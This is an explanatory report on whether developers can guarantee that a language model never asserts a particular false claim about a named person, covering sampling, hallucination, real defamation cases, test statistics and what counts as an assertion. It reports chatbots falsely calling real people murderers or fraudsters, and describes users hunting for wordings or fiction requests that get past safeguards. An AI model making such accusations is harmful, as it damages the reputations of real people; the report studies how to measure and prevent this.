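# Can AI developers guarantee that a model never makes a particular claim about a named person?

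## How a language model comes to say false things about a person

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models, as do the written summaries that some search engines place above their results. The text is fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Some hallucinations are false claims that real people committed crimes, and since 2023 a number of people and companies have taken complaints about them to courts and regulators. Some want damages, and some want the developer to make sure that the statement never appears again. Whether a developer can promise that depends first on how the statement arises.

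### Text from probabilities

A language model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores depend on everything in the model's context: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the user's question and the part of the answer already written. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

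p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called temperature. A second component, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens, one for each action a customer-service program might take next. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the most likely token's probability to 86.9% and reduces the least likely token's to 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, those probabilities are 45.3% and 7.9%.

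The exponential of a number is never zero, so under this formula every token has some chance of being chosen. At a temperature of 1, the unlikely token would come up about once in fifty draws, and the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 independent draws is about 85%. Developers often cut off the tail of the distribution, for instance by keeping only the k most likely tokens, which reduces the probability of the rest to exactly zero. But the cut is based on rank, regardless of meaning, so "convicted" stays in if it ranks high after someone's name.

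A claim about a person also takes more than one token, and many different token sequences can express it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of twenty tokens.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Most products sample, meaning the decoder draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. One different token early in an answer changes the context for every later token, so two runs of the same question can produce quite different answers.

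A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one ranks first. According to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, the company gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. After the engineers made the order of addition constant, all 1,000 matched. *How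 Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same batch effect as a current problem for anyone who relies on repeatable output.

Repeatability would not help much if a model has said something false about a person, since even a perfectly repeatable system can repeat a falsehood. Repeatability also holds only when the context is exactly the same. Hydari and Iqbal point out that stored memories and retrieved documents can change the context without the user seeing it. They say answers can also vary because a live web page has changed or because the service runs a different version of the model.

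### How a biography can have no source

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

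Kalai and colleagues explain false output in two parts, one for each stage in which developers build a model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model is adjusted to match the patterns in a huge body of text. A model can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so it can't distinguish a right date from a wrong one unless it has absorbed that particular fact. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of error at sorting valid statements from invalid ones. It follows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result holds on average over a class of facts, so it does not predict whether a model will make a particular accusation against a particular person.

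The second stage, post-training, is supposed to curb such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because of how models are tested. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

Private people are a hard case on this account because the training text contains few or no true facts about them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that a false continuation can be more probable than a true one when the correct facts are rare. The training text also contains many biographies and crime reports, and a model can follow their usual phrasing to continue an answer when it lacks facts about the person.

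Many models decline to answer questions about people they don't recognize, and researchers have found part of the mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) located internal signals that track whether a model can recall facts about a name. By altering those signals, they could make a model refuse questions about well-known subjects or invent attributes for unknown ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported something similar in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model the company studied declines by default, and familiarity with a subject switches that default off. A model can then invent details when a name is familiar but it has no specific facts about the person. This could plausibly happen to someone who shares a name with a person in the news.

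Models differ in how they answer questions about obscure people. In the tests behind *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), one group of models often answered "unknown", and another produced a confident biography every time. Developers cannot simply look up the cause of a particular error. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its own developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

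### The Holmen complaint

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT. The answer described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said he had been convicted of murdering them and of attempting to murder a third son, and sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but Trondheim is his home town, he has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. On 20 March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

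Nobody outside OpenAI has established where the story came from. noyb told the BBC that Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and had received "multiple different stories that were all incorrect" (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). It accepted that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer. noyb also searched newspaper archives for a murder case linked to his name and found none (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*). The Decoder's journalists tried five chatbots and could not reproduce the claim. noyb said the claim had also appeared in other users' accounts, but published no evidence of this. The most likely explanation is still that ChatGPT invented the story. It may have got the true details partly by luck, or from Holmen's earlier questions.

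By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had enabled ChatGPT to search the web when a user asks who someone is. ChatGPT then stopped calling Holmen a murderer, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). OpenAI cited the same change in its reply to the BBC. noyb was not satisfied, because the false material might still be inside the model, and OpenAI had said in an earlier case that it could block such data but not correct it. Holmen therefore wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) until its results about him are accurate. In November 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending, with the Irish regulator now leading it.

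The improvement is real, but it concerns one question asked of one version of a product. It does not show what the model would output with search switched off, or when a question does not trigger a search.

### Three origins of a false claim

Holmen's story appears to be an invention, a claim that no source contains. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a clearer case involving the American radio host Mark Walters. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, and the summary named Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling from it. No such lawsuit existed. ChatGPT elaborated when the journalist asked further questions. A developer cannot fix an invented claim by deleting its source, because it has none.

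Other false claims come from combining true statements about two different people. An AI summary in Microsoft's search engine Bing described the career of Jeffery Battle, who teaches about aerospace, and then, after the word "However", the sentence of Jeffrey Battle, who went to prison for seditious conspiracy. In a similar error, Microsoft's Copilot described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, according to The Decoder. His byline had appeared on articles about those crimes.

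A system can also repeat a source's errors or overstate what an accurate source says. Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI's training sources included social media and discussion forums, which can contain false statements about others (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). Overstatement is harder to distinguish from invention, as when a system cites real pages for a claim they do not support. The solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that Google's AI Overview did this when it falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company.

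These causes call for different remedies. Web search helps most against invented claims, because it gives the model documents to use where it had only patterns from its training. But it can also make the model more likely to confuse people, because a search for a name can return pages about different people who share it.

### Nora Pellworth, from prompt to screen

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A chatbot tells a user that Nora Pellworth, an architect, was convicted of fraud. She was not, but a different Nora Pellworth was, and accurate reports of that case are online. The architect is the *target person*. The *target claim* is the specific statement that must not appear, which a complaint, a settlement or a court order fixes in advance. In this example, the target claim is that the architect has a fraud conviction.

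Users always interact with a model as part of a *deployed system*, which also includes the model's instructions, search tools, filters and interface. Suppose someone asks such a system, "Who is Nora Pellworth?"

A developer can first intervene during training. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that at this stage OpenAI drops websites that mainly offer personal information, masks the names of private individuals, and trains its models to refuse requests for private details. A developer can also try to alter a finished model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material, which researchers call *unlearning*.

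A filter can block the question before the model processes it. If it doesn't, the system assembles the context, and the developer can add an instruction about the two women or fetch documents for the model to answer from (*retrieval grounding*). The model then produces its answer token by token, and software can rule out certain words at each step so that the answer obeys a formal rule (*constrained generation*).

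Once a draft exists, a *guard* can inspect it and either pass or block it. The guard may be a list of banned phrases or a *classifier gate*, a separately trained model that scores the text and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. The last step is *output verification*, which checks the draft's statements against evidence. The system has to hold the answer back until this check is complete.

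OpenAI already combines several of these measures. The Canadian regulators accepted that it might still be "difficult, or almost impossible" for the company to guarantee that ChatGPT would never output information shown to be inaccurate, because its answers do not come from a database of facts that someone could correct. They had examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired, and they judged the company's newer measures an adequate way to handle correction requests. They also found a gap that matters to both Pellworths. When OpenAI cannot verify that information is about the person complaining, as can happen when people share a name, it neither corrects nor blocks the information.

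The architect wants the chatbot to stop making one known statement about her, which is less than asking it to be accurate in general. The developer could ensure this by switching the chatbot off or making it refuse every question that contains her name, but then nobody could learn from it about her buildings or about the other woman's crime. Can the developer guarantee that its deployed system will never assert the target claim, whatever any user types, and still let it answer other questions about either Nora Pellworth?

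## What a guarantee can mean: never, almost never, and as far as tested

A developer who tells the architect "this will not happen again" might mean that its system cannot produce the claim, or only that the company did not see the claim when it checked. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask anyone who gives such an assurance to separate what they have proved, what they have measured and what they only expect. The table divides these meanings more finely, from the strongest promise to the weakest.

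| Promise | What the developer says | What it covers | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | The system cannot assert the target claim | Every prompt in every language, however often people ask | One assertion |
| Certificate | On any prompt, the probability of the target claim is below a proved limit | Every prompt in every language, but the risk adds up over repeated attempts | One prompt whose probability exceeds the limit |
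| Average rate | In a stated kind of use, fewer than a stated share of answers assert the claim | A particular mix of prompts and languages | More failures in a random sample of that use than chance could explain |
| Test result | A stated number of tests produced no assertion | The version, settings and kinds of prompt in the test | A flaw in the test |
| Commitment to take steps | The developer will do certain things, such as filter answers and act on reports | The developer's own conduct | Evidence that the developer did not do them |

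Developers also have to state which products and model versions each promise covers. A promise about one company's chatbot does not cover another company's product built on the same model.

"Never" means a probability of exactly zero, which softmax sampling cannot produce unless something else in the deployed system rules the claim out. "Never" can be refuted even before the claim has appeared in any test. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat all the possible answers to one prompt as a tree in which each branch is a token with its own probability. The tree is far too large to add up in full, but the combined probability of the forbidden answers in any part of it is a lower bound on the total. In one experiment, they asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary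 sampling found no forbidden answer and could show only that the probability of one was below about 5%. A search of the tree with the same budget proved that the probability was at least 6 in 10 million at one temperature setting. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which a developer has but a complainant usually does not.

If a certificate limits the probability of a claim to one in a billion per attempt, a single failure does not disprove the certificate, because the claim can still occur. The certificate is nevertheless a strong promise, because it holds even for prompts that hostile users write. Someone who makes a million attempts has at most about a one in a thousand chance of success. Domain certification is one way to obtain such a limit.

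An average failure rate depends heavily on which answers the developer counts. Suppose one in ten million of a chatbot's answers is about the architect, and every one of those calls her a fraudster. The company could truthfully promise that fewer than one in a million of its answers make that claim. She needs a rate for answers about her, and even that could hide a problem. If 1% of the questions about her are in German, and the chatbot gets all of those wrong and the rest right, the average failure rate is still only 1%.

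The two weakest promises give little assurance about what the system will do next. A clean test result describes only past outputs, so it remains true even if the claim appears the following day. Likewise, a developer can keep every commitment it made while its system still repeats the claim. The measures that Canadian regulators accepted from OpenAI are of this last kind.

### One in a million, a million times

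If each answer has probability p of asserting the target claim, and the answers are independent, the probability of at least one assertion in N answers is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of asserting the claim, the chance of at least one assertion in a million answers is about 63%. The expected number of assertions is one, but there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. After three million answers, the chance of at least one reaches 95%.

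So the same rate puts some people at more risk than others. If users ask about the architect 1,000 times a year, a rate of one in a million gives roughly a 0.1% chance that anyone sees the accusation that year. If users ask about a politician a million times a year, the chance is 63%. "Almost never" is therefore a more useful promise to a private person than to a famous one, at least while the private person stays obscure.

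Real prompts do not all carry the same risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a version of the formula that gives each prompt its own probability:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

They found that this total could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce the forbidden output.

### What clean tests can show

Now suppose a tester puts n prompts to the system and the target claim never appears. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

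p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that zero observed events does not mean zero risk, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

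By this rule, 300 clean tests support a limit of 1%. Showing that a rate is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean tests, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the formula to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

To have a good chance of passing, the system also has to fail considerably less often than promised. With a true failure rate of exactly one in a million, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through three million tests without a failure, compared with 74% if the rate were one in ten million.

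For the calculation to hold, the tester must fix the number of tests in advance, because stopping when the results look good invalidates the limit. The tests must also be independent, and *Two Conformal Constructions* warns that cases with a common author or related prompts may not be. Three million prompts generated from a hundred templates could provide far less evidence than three million independent prompts. The "95%" means that if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, the limits they calculated would be correct at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit from one set of tests.

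The tests must also detect the failures that occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to ask how thorough the search for side effects was before accepting a report of none. People can't read three million chatbot answers, so a program has to grade them. If the program misses half of the assertions, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, and the developer needs six million clean tests to restore the original limit.

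In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They then compared the rate of bad answers with the rate after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, though one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. This is good evidence for an average rate because the prompts come from actual use. But with about 700,000 samples, the researchers could expect to find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in more than about one in 35,000 answers. Their threshold was stricter than the rule of three because they required at least ten examples of each kind. They acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation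 of one million. The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products, so the measured rates may not apply to those uses.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Ordinary testing cannot distinguish between very small probabilities of failure. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample will almost always contain zero failures whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the risk without observing a failure.

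Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did this by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 prompts that asked for instructions. They calculated the probability that the model under test would answer each prompt with a particular forbidden sentence. Then they took a set of 100 to 1,000 prompts, fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, and used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The method relies on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. If p is the probability of the forbidden sentence, then in many cases −log(−log p) for the riskiest prompts rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

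The predictions for the worst prompt fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been very far off. About a third of the predictions were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the probabilities, gave predictions that were too low 72% of the time.

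The main experiments counted only one exact wording. Jones and colleagues note that the same instructions with the words in a different order would not have been counted. In the architect's case, paraphrases of the accusation would be missed in the same way. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers, searched them for a keyword, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They did not test whether the method works when the kinds of prompts people send change, or when there are more than a thousand times as many prompts as in the evaluation set.

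Another approach makes the rare event more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each answer by how probable it was under the original model relative to the altered one. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In the architect's case, a developer could make a copy of its model more likely to accuse her, then calculate how likely the original is to write the same sentences. The estimate would still depend on a second model to judge which answers accuse her.

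Failures also tend to cluster, which makes rare ones easier to measure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, 2026) calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 10 million ordinary samples. When they gave models many variants of the same school mathematics problems, a few values caused most of the errors. In one problem, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. By concentrating on such values and correcting for the uneven sampling, the researchers reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156.

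*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate still smaller probabilities, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. These methods make the average-rate promise much easier to support, but they do not certify it, because each estimate depends on the prompts the researchers chose.

### Users who search for a failure

Testing a random sample of ordinary questions supports the 3/n limit only for prompts drawn from the same distribution. Someone who wants the chatbot to accuse the architect will instead try one wording after another, keep the ones that come close and share any that work, so the limit does not apply to them.

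For example, a phrase might always produce the accusation but appear in only one in ten million ordinary questions about her. A test of three million randomly chosen questions would miss it 74% of the time. Once someone posts the phrase online, anyone can use it, so the earlier test no longer indicates how often the model will make the accusation.

Amer and colleagues express the point as a lower limit on expected loss. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, and an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, then the failure rate is at least α × σ, however high the guard's average accuracy. If one use in 10,000 is an attack and half of the attacks succeed, the system fails on average at least once in 20,000 uses, which is 50 times the promised rate of one in a million.

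Even users with no bad intentions can choose a much riskier wording by accident. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about one in a million to 19% when the request changed from "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" to a close paraphrase. The study tested requests for harmful material on small open models, so its figures do not carry over to questions about an architect. But they are a good reason to doubt any promise based on a handful of test questions.

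Deliberate attacks by the developer's own testers are useful for finding counterexamples. One successful attack disproves "never", and a prompt that succeeds often enough can disprove a certificate. A thousand failed attacks prove neither, and they don't give an average rate for ordinary use, because the testers chose prompts that would be difficult for the model.

### A model that always chooses the likeliest word

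A developer might try to avoid these probabilities by setting the model to choose its most likely token every time. If the developer also eliminates the rounding differences that can make such a model's output vary, each exact context always produces the same answer, so the probability of the target claim in that context is either 0 or 1.

This changes what several of the promises mean. One test shows whether the model makes the claim in one exact context, and repeating it adds nothing. A certificate with any limit below 100% becomes the same promise as "never", because the probability can only be zero or 100%. The average rate becomes the share of prompts that lead to the claim, weighted by how often people use each prompt. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured rare behaviour in this way in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, which looked at excessively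 long and repetitive answers. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates in actual use.

Always choosing the likeliest token seems to make failures less widespread. Angell and colleagues found that one Llama model, run this way, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. But with the likeliest token always chosen, a prompt that fails will fail for everyone who types it in the same context. The developer also still doesn't know how the model will respond to other wordings, or to the same wording after a different conversation.

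### A model that changes every month

Suppose instead that the developer replaces the model every month. A test result applies only to the version tested, so the developer needs about three million clean tests of each new version to promise a rate below one in a million. That isn't quite enough for a promise covering a whole year, because with twelve separate limits, each with 95% confidence, there could be as much as a 46% chance that at least one is wrong. To have 95% confidence in all twelve together, the developer would need about 5.5 million clean tests every month.

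A new version of a model can behave differently from the last. Williams and colleagues found that extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while some other kinds of bad output became rarer. For the typical category, rates varied more within one release, under the same model name, than from one release to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions during that time. A promise about "the current model" could therefore go out of date without any announcement.

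A proof about one model's internal numbers no longer applies once those numbers change. A proof about a separate guard can still apply after the model changes, if it covers any text the guard might receive and the developer leaves the guard in place. The guard's measured miss rate may not hold for a new model, which may phrase the accusation in ways the old one rarely did.

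## When an answer asserts the claim about the person

A tester who searches three million answers for failures needs a rule for what counts as one. "Nora Pellworth was convicted of fraud" is true of one of the two women with that name, so it is a failure only when it refers to the other. "The architect went to prison for swindling her clients" makes the same accusation without using Pellworth's name or the word "fraud".

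### A proposition, not a string of words

A string is a sequence of characters, and a computer can instantly check whether a text contains it. A proposition is what a statement conveys about the world, and it is either true or false. Many strings can express the same proposition. The string "Nora Pellworth was convicted of fraud" can express two different propositions if two people share that name, and it can also appear in a sentence that rejects the claim, such as "It is untrue that Nora Pellworth was convicted of fraud".

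The claim that this architect has a fraud conviction can be worded in many ways, so a ban on particular strings can only approximate a ban on the claim. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh suggests such a ban in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He argues that once someone tells an AI company about a false allegation, the company should add it to a table of forbidden assertions and check its outputs against the table. Volokh expects this filter to block some harmless mentions of the person and to miss some reworded accusations. He thinks it would still be enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation, because the company would only have to take reasonable steps.

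"Never" needs a definition that also covers rewordings. An answer asserts the target claim if a reasonable reader would understand it, in context, to present the architect's fraud conviction as a fact. In May 2026 a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), applied a similar standard to Google's AI Overviews, after two publishers complained that the overviews linked them to fraud schemes. The court started from the wording, but it also considered the surrounding text and any circumstances that readers could see. Neither the speaker's intent nor the publishers' own understanding of the text mattered. This standard suits language models because it can be applied without establishing intent.

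### Charged, sued or convicted

"The architect served two years for fraud" contains the target claim because it can't be true unless she has a conviction. But people can cheat their clients without ever being convicted, so a promise about the conviction doesn't cover "The architect cheated her clients", even though that sentence may be just as false and damaging. A complainant who wants it covered has to ask for a broader promise, as the Munich publishers did. The court barred Google from stating that they ran fraud schemes or were known for them.

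The wording matters most when the false claim is close to a true one. In June 2026, Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over AI answers about a case against him. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, had accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a federal court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations undecided because the facts were in dispute. He then settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the final judgment imposed a $100,000 penalty. The AI answers allegedly stated that a federal court had found him responsible for fraud, and he says they kept appearing after he told both companies about the error.

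One of the disputed answers, from X's chatbot Grok, began with "Yes" and attributed the finding of fraud to the SEC "and a federal court ruling". Volokh considers the SEC part true and the court part apparently false, so a guard for Grybniak would have to allow one and block the other. Volokh adds that this kind of overstatement is common in ordinary libel suits against newspapers.

If prosecutors had once charged the architect with fraud and then dropped the case, it would be true that she was charged with fraud but false that she was convicted of it. The target claim therefore has to specify the stage the case supposedly reached.

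### Ten answers about the architect

In the table, the user has asked about the architect Nora Pellworth unless the first column gives another request.

| Answer | Does it assert the target claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "A jury found her guilty of swindling her clients." | Yes | It cannot be true unless she has a fraud conviction. |
| Translation: "Die Architektin wurde wegen Betrugs verurteilt." | Yes | It expresses the same proposition in German. |
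| "Yes", after "Was the architect convicted of fraud?" | Yes | The question supplies the claim and the answer affirms it. |
| Hint: "Clients should look at the court records before hiring her." | No | The records might concern an unpaid bill or a planning dispute. |
| Hedge: "She was reportedly convicted of fraud." | Yes | Readers receive the accusation with no reason to doubt it. |
| Denial: "She has no fraud conviction. A different Nora Pellworth does." | No | It rejects the claim. |
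| Quotation: "A chatbot wrongly stated that she 'was convicted of fraud'." | No | It repeats the words in order to correct them. |
| A chapter of a novel, written at the user's request, in which she goes to prison for fraud | No | The user knows that the story is invented. |
| Summary: "The article you pasted says she was convicted of fraud." | No, if the article does say so | It describes a text that the user already has. |
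| "Nora Pellworth designed the city library", then, in a list of local fraud cases, "Nora Pellworth was convicted" | Yes, taken together | Each is true of one of the women, but nothing tells the user that there are two. |

A guard that inspects only the output would miss a one-word "Yes", because the word alone contains no claim about anyone. The guard has to check the question as well. In the Munich case, the search consisted of the name of a publisher's online shop and the German word for a fraud scheme, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overviews began with "Ja" ("Yes"). The court treated that opening as one sign that Google was making its own statement rather than only displaying search results.

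### Hedges, quotations and summaries

The verdict on "reportedly" is the easiest to dispute, because the word attributes the accusation to someone else, and if newspapers did print it, the sentence is literally true. But most readers will still think the architect has a conviction. An answer can describe the false reports without misleading readers this way if it adds that the reports were wrong. The Munich court was strict about hedging too. Its order for one of the publishers also covered the statement that there were signs of fraud schemes.

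The choice of what counts as asserting a claim can change a measured failure rate several times over. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four language models write short articles from conflicting accounts of an event, with about three false accounts for every true one. A language model then recorded whether each article contained the complete false claim, endorsed it or explicitly rejected it. In one set of 96 articles, 92 contained the claim, 14 endorsed it and 18 rejected it. The failure rate is 15% if only endorsements count, and 77% if every appearance without a rejection counts, which is the rule in the table above. When a second model graded the same articles, the rates were 9% and 69%. These rates are a poor guide to how an ordinary chatbot would perform, because Liu gave the writing models so much false material.

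Hedges also tend to disappear when software rewrites a text. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, describes an AI assistant that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores the promotion in its memory as a fact. In the same way, "reportedly convicted" in one conversation could become "convicted" in the next. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found similar changes when models answered questions about documents. One model presented a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok as uncontested fact.

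If a summary of a pasted article is accurate and attributes an accusation to the article, it gives the user no new reason to believe the accusation. If the model drops the attribution, the answer asserts the target claim. If the summary reports a conviction that the article never mentioned, the model has invented an accusation and attributed it to a source. ChatGPT did this to the radio host Mark Walters when it misdescribed a legal complaint, but a Georgia court dismissed his defamation suit against OpenAI in May 2025. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the court asked what a reasonable reader in the position of the journalist who received the answer could have concluded. A reader who had never seen the complaint might have understood the same words differently.

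Whether fiction asserts the claim also depends on the reader. Users can sometimes get around a chatbot's safeguards by asking for a scene from a play, but Volokh thinks this matters little for reputations. He argues that few people would go to the trouble, and that those who did would know the result was unreliable. That is convincing for the person who typed the request, but less so for someone who later sees a screenshot of the scene without the request. A developer can reasonably promise that its system will not present the claim as fact to the user, but it can't control what other people do with the fiction.

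A court order can also be broader than this definition of "assert". The Munich court prohibited Google from disseminating the claims as well as asserting them. A similar order for the architect might cover even an accurate summary of an article that accuses her, so the developer would need to know whether its promise covers disseminating the claim or only asserting it.

### Conclusions that readers draw for themselves

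The court also had to decide how far a ban on a statement extends to what the statement implies. The publishers wanted the court to prohibit the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court refused in paragraph 91 of the judgment because neither overview contained that claim. Readers might at most have formed this opinion of the publishers after reading the rest, and the court held that it could not prohibit an opinion that readers form for themselves.

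The court allowed an exception under which a claim "between the lines" can be unlawful if it is a factual claim and readers cannot avoid drawing it as a conclusion. It kept the exception narrow because speakers would otherwise have to guess every conclusion someone might draw and reject each one in advance, which would restrict free expression too much.

Someone can check whether a person was convicted of fraud, so the exception could apply to the architect. Advice to look at the court records does not meet the test, because a reader could think of several other reasons for giving it. The sentence "Since her release, the architect has had to repay the clients she defrauded" probably does meet it, although it never mentions a trial or a verdict. Reasonable people will disagree about some answers in between, and two testers could count them differently.

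The last pair of answers in the table can also lead readers to a false conclusion. A user who reads that Nora Pellworth designed a library, and a few minutes later that Nora Pellworth was convicted of a crime, has no reason to suspect that these are two people. Each answer is true on its own, so a promise about single answers would not cover this failure, and a guard that ignored the earlier conversation would not catch it.

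### Which Nora Pellworth

An answer can be about the architect without containing her name. It can use a nickname, a misspelling such as "Nora Pelworth", or "she" in reply to a question about her. It can also call her "the woman who designed the city library", which identifies her to any reader who knows or can look up who designed it. Google argued in a Munich court that its overviews never named one of the publishers and gave the other's name only in brackets. But the overviews named the first publisher's online shop, and the court held that readers could identify both companies.

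The opposite problem arises when an answer has the right name but the wrong person. A Bing summary, for example, merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace teacher and US Air Force veteran, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted man. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* explains that the convicted man belonged to the Portland Seven, a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

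A filter could not have relied on spelling to separate the two men. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reproduces Bing's summary with the convicted man's "Jeffrey", while *AI and Your Business Libel Risks*, from the law firm BCLP, has the teacher's "Jeffery". In the Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh points out that an ordinary search might have shown a story about each man, which might have helped the user realise that they were different people, but the AI summary removed that clue.

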